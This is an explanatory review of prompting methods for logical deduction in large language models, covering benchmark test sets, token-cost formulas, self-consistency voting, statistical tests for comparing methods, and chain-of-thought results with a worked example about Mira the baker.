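# Prompting methods for logical reasoning in large language models: accuracy, token cost and which gains last

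## What a deductive task asks of a language model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text a user gives it is the prompt. The wording of the prompt affects how often the model answers correctly, and the effect can be large on multi-step logic problems. Researchers have proposed many prompting methods to exploit this. Some make the model write out its reasoning, and others make it restate the problem or translate it for a separate program. Most of these methods use extra tokens to improve accuracy, and a gain on one model may disappear on its successor.

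A deductive task gives some premises, which are facts or rules, and asks what follows from them alone. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions into two formats. One gives a statement to judge true, false or unknown, and the other is a multiple-choice question in which one option fits all the premises. In one of the paper's examples, the premises are that metals conduct electricity, that anything made of iron is metal and that nails are made of iron. The statement to judge is that nails cannot conduct electricity. Most readers already know this is false, so a correct answer is weak evidence of deduction.

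### Entailment, contradiction and Uncertain

Premises entail a statement if the statement is true in every situation where all the premises are true. They contradict the statement if it is false in every such situation. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) writes entailment as P ⊨ Q and contradiction as P ⊨ ¬Q, where P is the premises and Q is the statement. If neither holds, the correct label is Uncertain, because the statement is true in some situations that fit the premises and false in others.

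Many papers call the Uncertain label Unknown. It is a fact about the premises, as definite as True or False, and is unrelated to the model's confidence. A model that answers Uncertain because it failed to follow the reasoning is guessing, even if the answer is correct.

The label Uncertain makes sense only on an open-world reading, where a statement that the premises neither prove nor refute stays unknown. A closed-world reading counts whatever is not provable as false. People read a railway timetable this way, assuming that a train it doesn't list doesn't run. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes both versions of its test set. The closed-world version has two labels and no negated facts, which would be redundant there. The open-world version allows negated facts and adds the third label. Because the choice changes answers, a prompt has to make the reading clear,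 usually by listing Uncertain among the options, as do the templates in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025).

### A worked example

Five premises are enough to show both kinds of answer.

- P1. Mira is a baker.
- P2. All bakers are early risers.
- P3. No early riser works nights.
- P4. Anyone who does not work nights is on the day rota.
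- P5. Some people on the day rota own bicycles.

Question A is whether the statement "Mira is on the day rota" is true. Three applications of a rule settle it:

1. From P1 and P2, Mira is an early riser.
2. From that and P3, Mira does not work nights.
3. From that and P4, Mira is on the day rota.

Each application of a rule is a hop, so the answer to Question A is True in three hops. P5 plays no part.

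Question B is whether the statement "Mira owns a bicycle" is true. P5 is the only premise about bicycles, and in logic "some" means "at least one". We can establish that the answer is Uncertain by finding two situations in which all five premises are true, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. Failing to find a proof is not enough, because the search may have missed one. Suppose that Mira and Jonas are the only people, and that both are bakers and early risers who are on the day rota and do not work nights. If both own bicycles, the premises and the statement are all true. If only Jonas owns one, the premises are still true but the statement is false. The answer is therefore Uncertain. On a closed-world reading it would be False, and "Mira does not own a bicycle" would be True.

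### Putting the question to a model

The simplest method is direct prompting, which several papers call "standard" prompting. It asks for the answer without written reasoning. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the problem, while a few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the problem. *Logic-LM* (2023), an early paper on translating problems for a logic program, uses two examples, and Saparov and He (2022) use eight in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. A few-shot prompt can also be direct if its examples show answers without reasoning.

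A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before its answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Direct prompting therefore makes less difference with such a model, and the user usually pays for the reasoning tokens anyway.

### The test sets

Much of the evidence on prompting for deduction comes from six test sets. Papers rarely use all of a large test set, so the table also gives the subset that *Logic-LM* used and several later papers reused.

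| Test set | Answers | Size | Depth | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | True, False | Unlimited; common subset 500 | 1, 3 or 5 hops | Program, using templates |
| ProofWriter | True, False, Unknown | Five sets of 100,000; common subset 600 | 0 to 5 hops | Program, using templates |
| LogicalDeduction | 3, 5 or 7 options | 1,500; common subset 300 | 3, 5 or 7 objects to put in order | Program, using templates |
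| FOLIO | True, False, Unknown | 1,430; common subset 204 | 0 to 7 hops | People |
| AR-LSAT | 5 options | 2,046; common subset 230 | No hop count | People (exam setters) |
| ProverQA | True, False, Uncertain | 1,500 | 1 to 9 hops | Logic from a program, wording from a language model |

Saparov and He's program for generating PrOntoQA draws up a small hierarchy of concepts, follows it upwards for the chosen number of hops, and turns each link into a sentence such as "Every cat is a carnivore". The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". Most versions use invented words such as "wumpus" instead of real concepts, so that a model cannot answer from memory. With real concepts and true facts, the 2022 model that Saparov and He tested did much better, and its accuracy no longer fell between three and five hops.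 Question B could not appear in PrOntoQA, because the premises there always prove or refute the statement.

ProofWriter has the same stilted English ("If someone is young and not kind then they are big") but more varied rules, and its open-world version adds the third label. Problems in both sets are long for their content. In the samples that *Prove What You Can* (2026) uses, ProofWriter problems average 15.3 premises and PrOntoQA problems 17.3, compared with 5.3 for FOLIO.

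LogicalDeduction is part of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. A typical problem describes a sedan, a convertible and a truck at a car show. The truck is the newest and the sedan is older than the convertible, so the correct option is that the convertible is the second-newest. Alkhairy, Homer and O'Connor (2025), in *A Semantic Parsing Algorithm to Solve Linear Ordering Problems*, note that the program that generated the problems always fixes the whole order, which leaves exactly one correct option. Their system uses a hand-built grammar and a constraint solver, with no language model, and answered all 1,500 questions correctly. The wording of the questions is regular enough for a few dozen phrase rules to cover it.

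FOLIO is a different sort of text. Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, had students and researchers write it, at a cost of 980 hours, and its vocabulary runs to 4,351 words where ProofWriter has 101. It is not free of templates, though. The writers made up 753 of the conclusions from scratch, with random Wikipedia pages for ideas. For the other 682 they started from a machine-made chain of syllogisms and supplied the nouns and the phrasing. (The two figures add up to 1,435; the abstract gives 1,430.)

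*AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) takes its questions from the Law School Admission Test of 1991 to 2016. They are puzzles about ordering people, splitting them into groups or assigning them to slots, such as placing each of seven directors on one of two committees under five rules. About a quarter of the test questions ask what must be true or must be false, which is entailment or contradiction. Another quarter ask what could be true or could be false, which only requires that the premises leave that possibility open. *From LSAT* (2021) lists 2,091 questions on 360 passages in the full set. Ni and colleagues found annotation errors in the test questions and made a corrected version with 229. They also found that a recent model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 95.65% on AR-LSAT with ordinary written reasoning, so even these exam questions no longer separate the best models well.

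ProverQA falls between the two kinds. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*. They had a language model invent a background story, used the theorem prover Prover9 to build the logic backwards from the conclusion, and had the language model translate the formulas into sentences that fit the story. They also added irrelevant premises and shuffled the order. The set has 500 easy problems of one or two steps, 500 medium problems of three to five, and 500 hard problems of six to nine.

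Results on template text are a poor guide to results on human-written text. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, further on ProofWriter, its score rose by 12.4 points on PrOntoQA, which also uses template text, but fell by 13.6 on FOLIO, which was written by people. Prompting showed a milder split. Across the seven models they tested, asking for written reasoning added an average of 16.6 points on PrOntoQA and 14.4 on ProofWriter, but only 5.4 on FOLIO. FOLIO had at least as much room for improvement as PrOntoQA, since direct answers averaged about 68% on FOLIO and 71% on PrOntoQA.

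Outside knowledge may be part of the reason. Nguyen and colleagues designed a prompt that holds the model to the given rules. It beat ordinary written reasoning on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction but not on FOLIO, whose premises mostly agree with the real world. On a FOLIO question about the tennis player Djokovic, models using ordinary written reasoning tended to reach their answer by adding that he is famous and an athlete, which the premises did not mention. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, part of a model's FOLIO score comes from using outside knowledge, which a deductive task forbids.

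### Three jobs a prompt can help with

A model that gets a deductive problem wrong may have misread a premise, applied an unhelpful rule or stopped at the wrong point. A prompt that reduces one of these errors may not reduce the others.

Reading the premises means taking from each sentence what it means and no more. Anyone who reads "some" in P5 as "all" will answer True to Question B. Qi and colleagues give examples of misreadings from FOLIO. In one, everyone either studies or teaches, Jerry does not teach, and the statement to judge is that Jerry is not young. The model correctly inferred that Jerry studies and is therefore a student and a human, but then concluded that he is "not old" and answered False. The premises imply nothing about Jerry's age, so the right label is Uncertain. In another case, a premise stated that Beijing had hosted both the Summer and the Winter Olympics, but the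 model wrote that there was no information about a Winter Olympics.

Human writers make this job harder by leaving out what seems obvious, creating gaps that are rare in template text. Schoelkopf and colleagues had to add common knowledge to FOLIO's premises where the proof needed it, such as the fact that if place A is in place B and B is in C, then A is in C.

Choosing the next rule is easy in the Mira problem because only one rule leads to anything new at each point. Adding the premise "All bakers wear aprons" creates a fork at the first hop, where one branch is valid but useless for Question A. Saparov and He converted each sentence of the model's written reasoning back into logic and checked it. On five-hop problems with invented words, 93.2% of the steps were valid by the rules of the test and 5.9% were invalid. In the proofs that failed, the first departure from the correct path was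 most often a valid step down the wrong branch of a fork like this one, and the longer the model stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. When the premises came in the reverse of the order that the proof needed, five-hop accuracy fell to chance.

The model in that experiment dates from 2022, and its error rates are long out of date, but models still had the same difficulty in 2024. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, the hard ProverQA problems and asked for written reasoning. It got 50.0% right. Removing the irrelevant premises raised its score to 57.4%, and also putting the remaining premises in the order of the proof raised it to 62.4%. On the easy problems, the two changes together added 1.4 points. Irrelevant premises make a problem harder to read as well as making it harder to choose a rule, so the experiment does not isolate the choice of rule.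 It does show that tidying the premises can only help so much, since GPT-4o still got more than a third of the hard problems wrong after both changes.

Finally, the model has to stop at the right point. For True and False the signal is clear, because the statement or its negation appears among the derived facts, but a model can still miss it. In a third FOLIO case from Qi and colleagues, the model derived that Robert Lewandowski no longer plays for Bayern Munich. It then answered Uncertain to the statement that he plays there, giving as its reason that the premises did not name his current team.

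Uncertain has no such signal, so the model has to establish that nothing further would help. In the procedure Tafjord and colleagues give, the model derives a fact that follows in one hop, adds it to the premises, and repeats until it finds nothing new. It then looks for the statement in the resulting list, and after that for its negation. If neither is there, the answer is Unknown. For Mira the list ends after three facts (early riser, does not work nights, on the day rota), none of which mentions bicycles. Tafjord and colleagues concede that this is inefficient, since the model proves everything provable before it looks at the question. The number of derived facts is still manageable in their deepest open-world problems, at 9.1 on average and 21 at most.

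The procedure works because ProofWriter's rules are all plain if-then rules. FOLIO also has "either this or that" premises, and some of their consequences appear only when the solver takes each case in turn, so a list of one-hop conclusions can end too early. FOLIO and ProverQA use full first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", for which no procedure is certain to halt on every problem whose answer is Uncertain. Every question in PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction has a provable answer, so doing well on those two sets does not show that a method can handle Question B.

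## How to compare two methods fairly

A method that calls the model seven times will often beat one that calls it once, because generating more text tends to raise accuracy regardless of the text's purpose. To judge the method, a reader needs to know how many tokens it used per question and how much its score could have varied by chance.

### The cost of one answer

Providers charge one price for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and usually a higher price for output tokens, which the model generates. Reasoning tokens count as output even though the user doesn't see them in the answer, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains. The cost of answering one question is a sum over every call the method makes:

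C = Σ [ I × a + (V + R) × b ]

Here I, V and R are the numbers of input, visible output and reasoning tokens in a call, and a and b are the prices of one input token and one output token.

Suppose that input costs $2 per million tokens and output $10 (both prices are invented). A one-call method that reads a 300-token prompt and writes 200 tokens costs $0.0026. A seven-call method writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times. If each call writes 200 tokens and rereads everything so far, the input grows from 300 tokens in the first call to 1,500 in the last. The seven calls use 6,300 input tokens and 1,400 output tokens in total and cost $0.0266, about ten times as much as the one-call method. With a reasoning model that adds 1,000 reasoning tokens to every call, the costs rise to $0.0126 for one call and $0.0966 for seven. Some providers discount input that they have already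 processed, which would reduce the seven-call method's cost.

English text uses roughly four tokens for every three words. OpenAI equates 100 tokens with about 75 words, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words. The five premises about Mira have 33 words, so they come to about 44 tokens. Logical formulas will use more than this rule suggests, because brackets and symbols can take tokens of their own. Models also split text differently, so the same token count on two models may not represent the same amount of text.

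### How cost grows with examples and samples

A description of a method is enough to work out how its token use will grow. Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*, call this growth token complexity. They count a question with its shortest possible answer as one unit. Written reasoning adds an overhead α, so a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt uses 1 + α. Each of k worked examples adds another question, answer and piece of reasoning. If the method samples p separate chains of thought, it repeats the whole exchange p times, and the total is

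p × (1 + k) × (1 + α)

Big-O notation describes how a quantity grows, ignoring constants. Token use is O(1) for a zero-shot prompt, O(k) for a few-shot prompt with k examples, and O(pk) if the few-shot prompt is run with p sampled chains. Doubling both the examples and the chains therefore roughly quadruples token use.

Sypherd and colleagues checked these predictions on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ten chains used 9.9 times the tokens of one, almost exactly as predicted. Few-shot chain-of-thought was predicted to use five times as many tokens as direct prompting but used only three times as many. One reason is that the models reasoned without being told to. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote 197 tokens on average when given only a school maths question, and 199 when also told to think step by step. If a paper finds little benefit from asking for reasoning, its models may already have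 been reasoning in the "direct" baseline.

The analysis adds input and output tokens together, which can mislead when their prices differ. On BBH, a collection of hard BIG-bench tasks, three worked examples raised the same model's accuracy from 82.3% to 87.2% and its token use from 383 to 1,012 per question. The increase was all in input tokens, while output fell from 242 tokens to 182. At the invented prices above, the examples multiply the token count by 2.6 but the cost by 1.3.

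In experiments by Sypherd and colleagues, extra samples required far more tokens than examples did for each point of accuracy gained. Averaged over the models and test sets, moving from direct prompting to few-shot chain-of-thought added 65 tokens per question for each point gained. Moving from there to ten chains added about 6,700 tokens per question for each further point.

### Self-consistency as the baseline

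*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, the usual way to combine several chains. The model answers the same chain-of-thought prompt several times. Its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, stays above zero so that the chains differ. A program then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common answer. If five chains on Question B end in Uncertain, True, Uncertain, Uncertain and False, the result is Uncertain. With 40 chains, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This gain was on arithmetic, and the model is now very old.

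Voting helps when correct chains agree and wrong ones give different answers, as they can in arithmetic. A True-or-False problem has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong chains agree, and voting helps only if a single chain is right more than half the time. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a binomial model, which treats each chain as an independent toss of a weighted coin. If a single chain has a 60% chance of being right, a vote of five has a 68% chance and a vote of fifteen 79%. If a single chain has a 40% chance, the same votes lower it to 32% and 21%. As the number of chains grows, accuracy on a True-or-False test set approaches the share of questions that a single chain gets right more than half the time.

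Self-consistency, or voting over several reasoning chains, can make a weak model less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that when small models attempted hard science problems, a vote over 64 chains did worse than a single chain on most problems. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared always voting over five chains with an ideal rule that votes only when voting helps. On small models, the ideal rule was more accurate in all 12 cases and used 23–30% of the computation. No real system has such a rule, but the result shows that self-consistency is a baseline that can be beaten.

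Self-consistency works with any number of chains, so its accuracy can be plotted against the number of tokens used. Mirzaei (2026) did this in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, which compares methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion at matched token use. Mirzaei saved computation by generating 16 chains per question once and sampling smaller groups from them. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 70.1% with one chain (297 tokens) to 80.9% with 16 (4,749 tokens).

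An expensive method is worth its cost only if its accuracy is above this curve at the same cost. The seven-call method above costs $0.0266, and ten independent attempts at the one-call method cost $0.0260. If the provider charges only once for a prompt shared by several samples, $0.0266 buys thirteen attempts. Showing that the seven-call method beats a single $0.0026 attempt does not show that its criticism and rewriting helped.

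### The case for matched cost

Wang, Jain and colleagues made this argument with an experiment on seven strategies. Besides self-consistency, they tested these six:

- Multi-agent debate, where copies of the model argue over an answer
- Reflexion, where the model reflects on an attempt and tries again
- Plan and Solve, where it plans first
- Least to Most, where it splits the question into smaller ones
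- Progressive Hints, where earlier answers serve as hints
- Tree of Thoughts, where it searches through partial solutions and rates them

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The main datasets covered mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA), commonsense questions (CSQA) and multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA), with 100 questions from each dataset. In the main comparison, each strategy could use at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. This allowed 20 chains for self-consistency, 18 calls for debate and 19 for Reflexion.

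Self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on every dataset except HotpotQA, where it did about as well. It also beat most of the other strategies, though Plan and Solve combined with voting did better on HotpotQA. Debate improved little after its first round, and the agents' answers became less varied as they read one another's work.

Tree of Thoughts was the main exception. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, its top answer with GPT-4 was right 74% of the time, against 17% for 100 ordinary chains. With GPT-3.5, which method did better depends on the scoring. Wang and colleagues write that simple sampling did better, and at least one of its 100 chains was right on 46% of puzzles, against 35% for Tree of Thoughts. But when only the top answer counted, Tree of Thoughts led 25% to 4%.

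The same experiment shows why the number of calls is a poor measure of compute. A strategy that packed four answers into each call did better than self-consistency per call, but never per token.

None of these datasets consists of deductive tasks, and none of the models is a reasoning model. Mirzaei also points out that the 2024 results have no error bars or significance tests, and estimates that even a careful comparison on 100 questions is uncertain by 3 to 8 points either way. The claim that self-consistency usually wins depends on those results, but the argument for matching costs doesn't.

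### How large chance differences are

A test set is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and another sample would give another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for a 95% interval around an accuracy A measured on n questions:

A ± 1.96 × √( A(1 − A) / n )

With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. The difference between two methods is even less certain because both scores vary. The table applies the formula to the usual subsets of the deductive test sets, assuming both methods score about 80%.

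| Test set | Questions | One score | Difference between two separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 204 | ± 5.5 points | ± 7.8 points |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | ± 5.2 | ± 7.3 |
| LogicalDeduction | 300 | ± 4.5 | ± 6.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 500 | ± 3.5 | ± 5.0 |
| ProofWriter | 600 | ± 3.2 | ± 4.5 |

The AR-LSAT figures are probably too small. Each puzzle has several questions, so a model that misreads one puzzle may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the uncertainty on one reading test.

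Random sampling of answers adds more noise. According to *evalci* (2026), two tests of the same model can give scores that differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In one of Miller's worked examples, a test with 198 questions and one answer to each would reliably detect only gaps of 13.2 points or more. Sampling ten answers to each question lowers that minimum to 7.5 points.

When two methods answer the same questions, a paired test can detect smaller differences than an unpaired one. Questions that both methods get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the questions where exactly one method is right. It calculates the probability that coin tosses would split those questions at least as unevenly (the p-value). Suppose method A gets 160 of 200 questions right and method B gets 170. If exactly one method is right on 14 questions, B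 is right on 12 of them and A on 2, and the p-value is 0.013. If exactly one is right on 50 questions, B is right on 30 and A on 20, and the p-value is 0.20. The five-point gap is convincing in the first case but could easily be due to chance in the second.

Testing many pairs also raises the chance of a false positive. With eight independent comparisons of equally good methods, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about a third. The Holm correction adjusts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, capping each result at 1.

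Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used both procedures. They gave GPT-4o-mini 200 questions from each of six datasets and compared four techniques: zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting, retrieval of the five most similar solved examples for each question, and automatic rewriting of the prompt. Where a dataset had a single winner, they tested the winner against the runner-up, or against each runner-up if there was a tie for second place, which made eight comparisons. The smallest p-value was 0.219, for a score of 71.5% against 69.5%. That value corresponds to six questions that only one of the two techniques answered correctly, split five to one. After correction, all eight p-values were 1.000.

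This result is weak evidence about whether the four techniques differ. The best and second-best scores are close almost by definition, and in the 71.5% case both came from few-shot prompting with different numbers of examples. Krazius and colleagues did not test wider gaps, such as the one between 54.5% for zero-shot prompting and 66.0% for retrieval on elementary maths. They also ran each configuration only once and left out chain-of-thought. Their tests do show that the top scores in the table are too close to name a winner. Detecting small real differences would take far more questions. Miller estimates that it takes about 1,000 to detect a three-point gap four times out of five.

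### Other ways to get a false winner

A program usually extracts the final answer from the model's text, and it can miss a correct one. It may mark "this cannot be determined" wrong when the expected label is "Uncertain", while a method whose examples show that label gains a point for formatting. Sypherd and colleagues saw some similar extraction errors. Mirzaei tested the extraction program beforehand by feeding it known correct answers in six formats.

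Limits on output length can also decide a comparison. Mirzaei capped each call at 1,024 tokens, and on competition maths the program found no final answer in 16% of one method's outputs. Methods that vote over several samples lost under 1% of their answers, since they need only some of their chains to finish. The risk is greater with reasoning models, whose hidden tokens count toward the same limit. Leaving extremely long outputs out of the token count makes a method appear to use fewer tokens than it does. Sypherd and colleagues excluded these and empty outputs, which together made up 8.6% of the total for one model and prompt.

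A fair comparison needs equally careful worked examples for both methods. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Sypherd and colleagues found that few-shot chain-of-thought scored 0.9% lower than the zero-shot version, although it did better on their other two test sets. This may be because the reasoning in the MMLU examples was much shorter. If researchers refine the examples for their own method but take the baseline's from a standard package, the difference in scores may come from the examples rather than the methods. The 2022 self-consistency experiments avoided this problem by using the same examples for one reasoning chain and for forty.

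A baseline score copied from an older paper may not be comparable with a new result, because the earlier experiment may have used another version of the model, another output limit or other questions. For example, a score on the original AR-LSAT is not comparable with one on Ni and colleagues' corrected version. A published average also doesn't show which questions the old method got right, so a paired test is possible only if someone reruns the baseline or the individual answers have been released.

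## Step-by-step reasoning: chain-of-thought prompts

A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. It needs only one call and no other software, so most papers use it as the baseline for more elaborate methods. The few-shot form includes examples of worked reasoning, while the zero-shot form includes only an instruction to reason step by step.

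### The two original prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Earlier few-shot prompts mostly paired each example question with a bare answer, and the paper added the working before the answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls, buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. The standard prompt gives only "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought prompt gives the same sentence after showing that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Eight such examples raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths test, from 17.9% to about 57%.

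A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could reason step by step without the examples. They put the question after "Q:" and began the answer with "Let's think step by step" for the model to continue. In a second call, they gave the model its reasoning followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", so that a program could extract the label. With current models, one call is usually enough if the prompt specifies the format of the last line.

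When Kojima and colleagues tested one GPT-3 model on GSM8K, most of the gain came from the reasoning rather than the examples. With direct prompting, the model scored 10.4% with no examples and 15.6% with eight. It scored 40.7% with the "step by step" sentence and no examples, and 48.7% with eight examples that included written reasoning.

They also tested a task closer to deduction, in which a coin starts heads up, four people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. CoT raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing would score 50%, so something other than poor reasoning was lowering the baseline. When they ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", direct prompting scored 53.8% and CoT 87.8%. Changing how they extracted the answer cut the gain from 79 points to 34.

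### The Mira problem with a zero-shot prompt

To ask Question A this way, a user could list the five premises and add: "Using only the premises, decide whether the statement 'Mira is on the day rota' is True, False or Uncertain. Let's think step by step. End with 'Answer:' and the label." An ideal response would be:

> Mira is a baker. All bakers are early risers, so Mira is an early riser. No early riser works nights, so Mira does not work nights. Anyone who does not work nights is on the day rota, so Mira is on the day rota. Answer: True

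This chain has 46 words, or about 61 tokens at 75 words per 100 tokens. A direct response, "Answer: True", has about three tokens, so the chain uses about twenty times as much output. The total cost rises by less because the prompt is about 80 tokens either way. At the invented prices used earlier, the chain costs about $0.0008 and the direct answer about $0.0002.

Real chains are longer than the Mira chain, which reaches its answer after about 210 characters. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how many characters came before the answer in each output. On FOLIO, the average ranged from 488 to 1,583, depending on the model.

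### Why written steps help

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in the single pass through its network that produces each token. To answer Question A directly, it has to get from "baker" to "day rota" before it produces the word "True", without writing down the facts in between. A chain of thought splits this three-hop problem into three one-hop problems. Once the model has written "Mira is an early riser", that fact is part of its input, and the next sentence needs only that fact and P3.

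Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations by changing what the model wrote. The first was that any extra tokens would help by giving the model more computation, but accuracy stayed close to the direct baseline when the model wrote a row of dots before its answer. The second was that the prompt merely brings up relevant knowledge from training. If so, reasoning written after the answer should also help, but it didn't.

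The test with dots is the weaker of the two. Each row of dots was only as long as the equation the problem needed, far shorter than a full chain of thought, so extra computation may still help. Both tests also used arithmetic problems and models from 2022. Even so, they support asking for the label last, because a request for "the answer, with an explanation" can lead the model to answer before it reasons, which is the order that failed.

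### How much CoT adds, by type of task

Sprague and colleagues first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared CoT with direct prompting on the same model and test set. Across the 1,218 comparisons in these papers, the average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. For all other tasks together, the average score was 56.1% without CoT and 56.8% with it.

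They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets with zero-shot prompts. The table gives the averages over all the models.

| Type of task | Direct | CoT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic, including formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers tasks that combine several inferences with common sense. Much of the gain on knowledge questions came from mathematical questions. About a tenth of MMLU items had an equals sign in the question or the response, and these items accounted for more than half of the improvement for 11 of the 14 models.

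The symbolic row mixes deductive sets with other puzzles, and the individual scores are less even. On FOLIO, the 14 models average 58.1% with direct prompting and 64.7% with CoT. This 6.6-point gain is close to the 5.4 points that Qi and colleagues found with other models. GPT-4o improved most, by 17.2 points, but the program that extracted the answers found no answer in 12.3% of its direct outputs, so some of its improvement may be due to formatting.

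CoT added only about two points on the LSAT's analytical puzzles, the kind in AR-LSAT. Sprague and colleagues count these puzzles as soft reasoning, although they are deductive. The models tested could hardly do them with or without written steps. The best score was 38.3%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where guessing gives 20%. Kimi-K2.5 scored more than 95% on AR-LSAT, also with ordinary written reasoning, so the result depended heavily on the models.

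Worked examples made little difference on most datasets but greatly improved accuracy on ContextHub, a set of logic problems with the labels True, False and Neither. On its harder deductive questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 45.0% with zero-shot CoT and 90.2% with three worked examples, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 50.0% to 82.6%. With direct prompting and examples, the two models reached only 42.5% and 53.6%, so they needed the reasoning as well. Four common phrasings of the zero-shot prompt gave similar accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that adding examples is a better use of time than rewording the instruction.

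All 14 models have since been superseded. The newest were from mid-2024 and none was a reasoning model, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to current models, though the ranking of tasks may be more reliable. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that CoT helped only models of around 100 billion parameters, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. That limit no longer held in the 2024 experiments, where Llama 3.1 8B gained 16.8 points on symbolic tasks.

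### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues also asked which part of solving a problem CoT improves. They split the work into planning (turning the question into a formal specification) and execution (working out the answer from that specification). For logic problems, the specification is a set of formulas. The model can then answer immediately, reason through the formulas in writing, or pass them to the solver Z3. The table shows the results for two models on FOLIO and on ContextHub's easier deductive questions, all with worked examples in the prompt.

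| Method | ContextHub, Llama 3.1 70B | ContextHub, GPT-4o mini | FOLIO, Llama 3.1 70B | FOLIO, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50.0% | 44.3% | 69.5% | 64.0% |
| CoT | 67.5% | 59.2% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 53.5% | 56.2% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Plan, then CoT | 65.5% | 63.2% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then solver | 91.7% | 90.7% | 70.0% | 62.6% |

Sprague and colleagues conclude that CoT mainly helps a model carry out a plan, and that a solver does this better. Llama's results on ContextHub fit this conclusion. A plan alone added 3.5 points, written reasoning added 17.5, and the solver added more than 40. GPT-4o mini's results fit less well, since a plan alone gave it most of the gain it got from CoT.

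On FOLIO, the solver did slightly worse than CoT. Z3 could not run 16.7% of Llama's translations or 25.1% of GPT-4o mini's, and the researchers replaced each missing answer with a random guess. CoT does worse than a solver when the text is easy to translate, but on sentences written by people, these models' translation errors offset the solver's advantage in execution.

### How chains fail on deduction

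In Saparov and He's PrOntoQA experiments, failed proofs usually first went wrong at a valid step in an unhelpful direction. Smaller models more often went wrong first by skipping a step or making an invalid one, but those errors became rarer as models grew, and poor choice of direction became the main problem. It remained the main problem with self-consistency, and when the worked examples showed a search backing out of dead ends.

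A chain can go wrong in other ways too:

- **An invented rule.** One invalid chain in Saparov and He's account uses "Every carnivore is a cat", which reverses a premise. The equivalent for Mira would be "All early risers are bakers".
- **A skipped condition.** The chain applies ProofWriter's rule about people who are "young and not kind" to someone known only to be young.
- **A loop.** The chain derives that Mira is an early riser, returns to P1, and derives it again, possibly until it reaches the output limit.
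- **An early stop.** The chain ends while a useful rule is still available.

Saparov and He's figures cannot measure how often models skip conditions, because every PrOntoQA rule has only one condition. Saparov and He also did not count loops.

An early stop on Question A could look like this:

> Mira is a baker, so she is an early riser. No early riser works nights, so Mira does not work nights. No premise mentions Mira's rota. Answer: Uncertain

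Every sentence before the answer is correct. No premise does mention Mira's rota, but P4 still applies to her. On Question B, a chain can make all three hops correctly and then go one too far:

> Mira is on the day rota. People on the day rota own bicycles, so Mira owns a bicycle. Answer: True

The word "some" has disappeared from P5. The bad step has the same form as the three good ones before it, so someone reading quickly could easily miss it.

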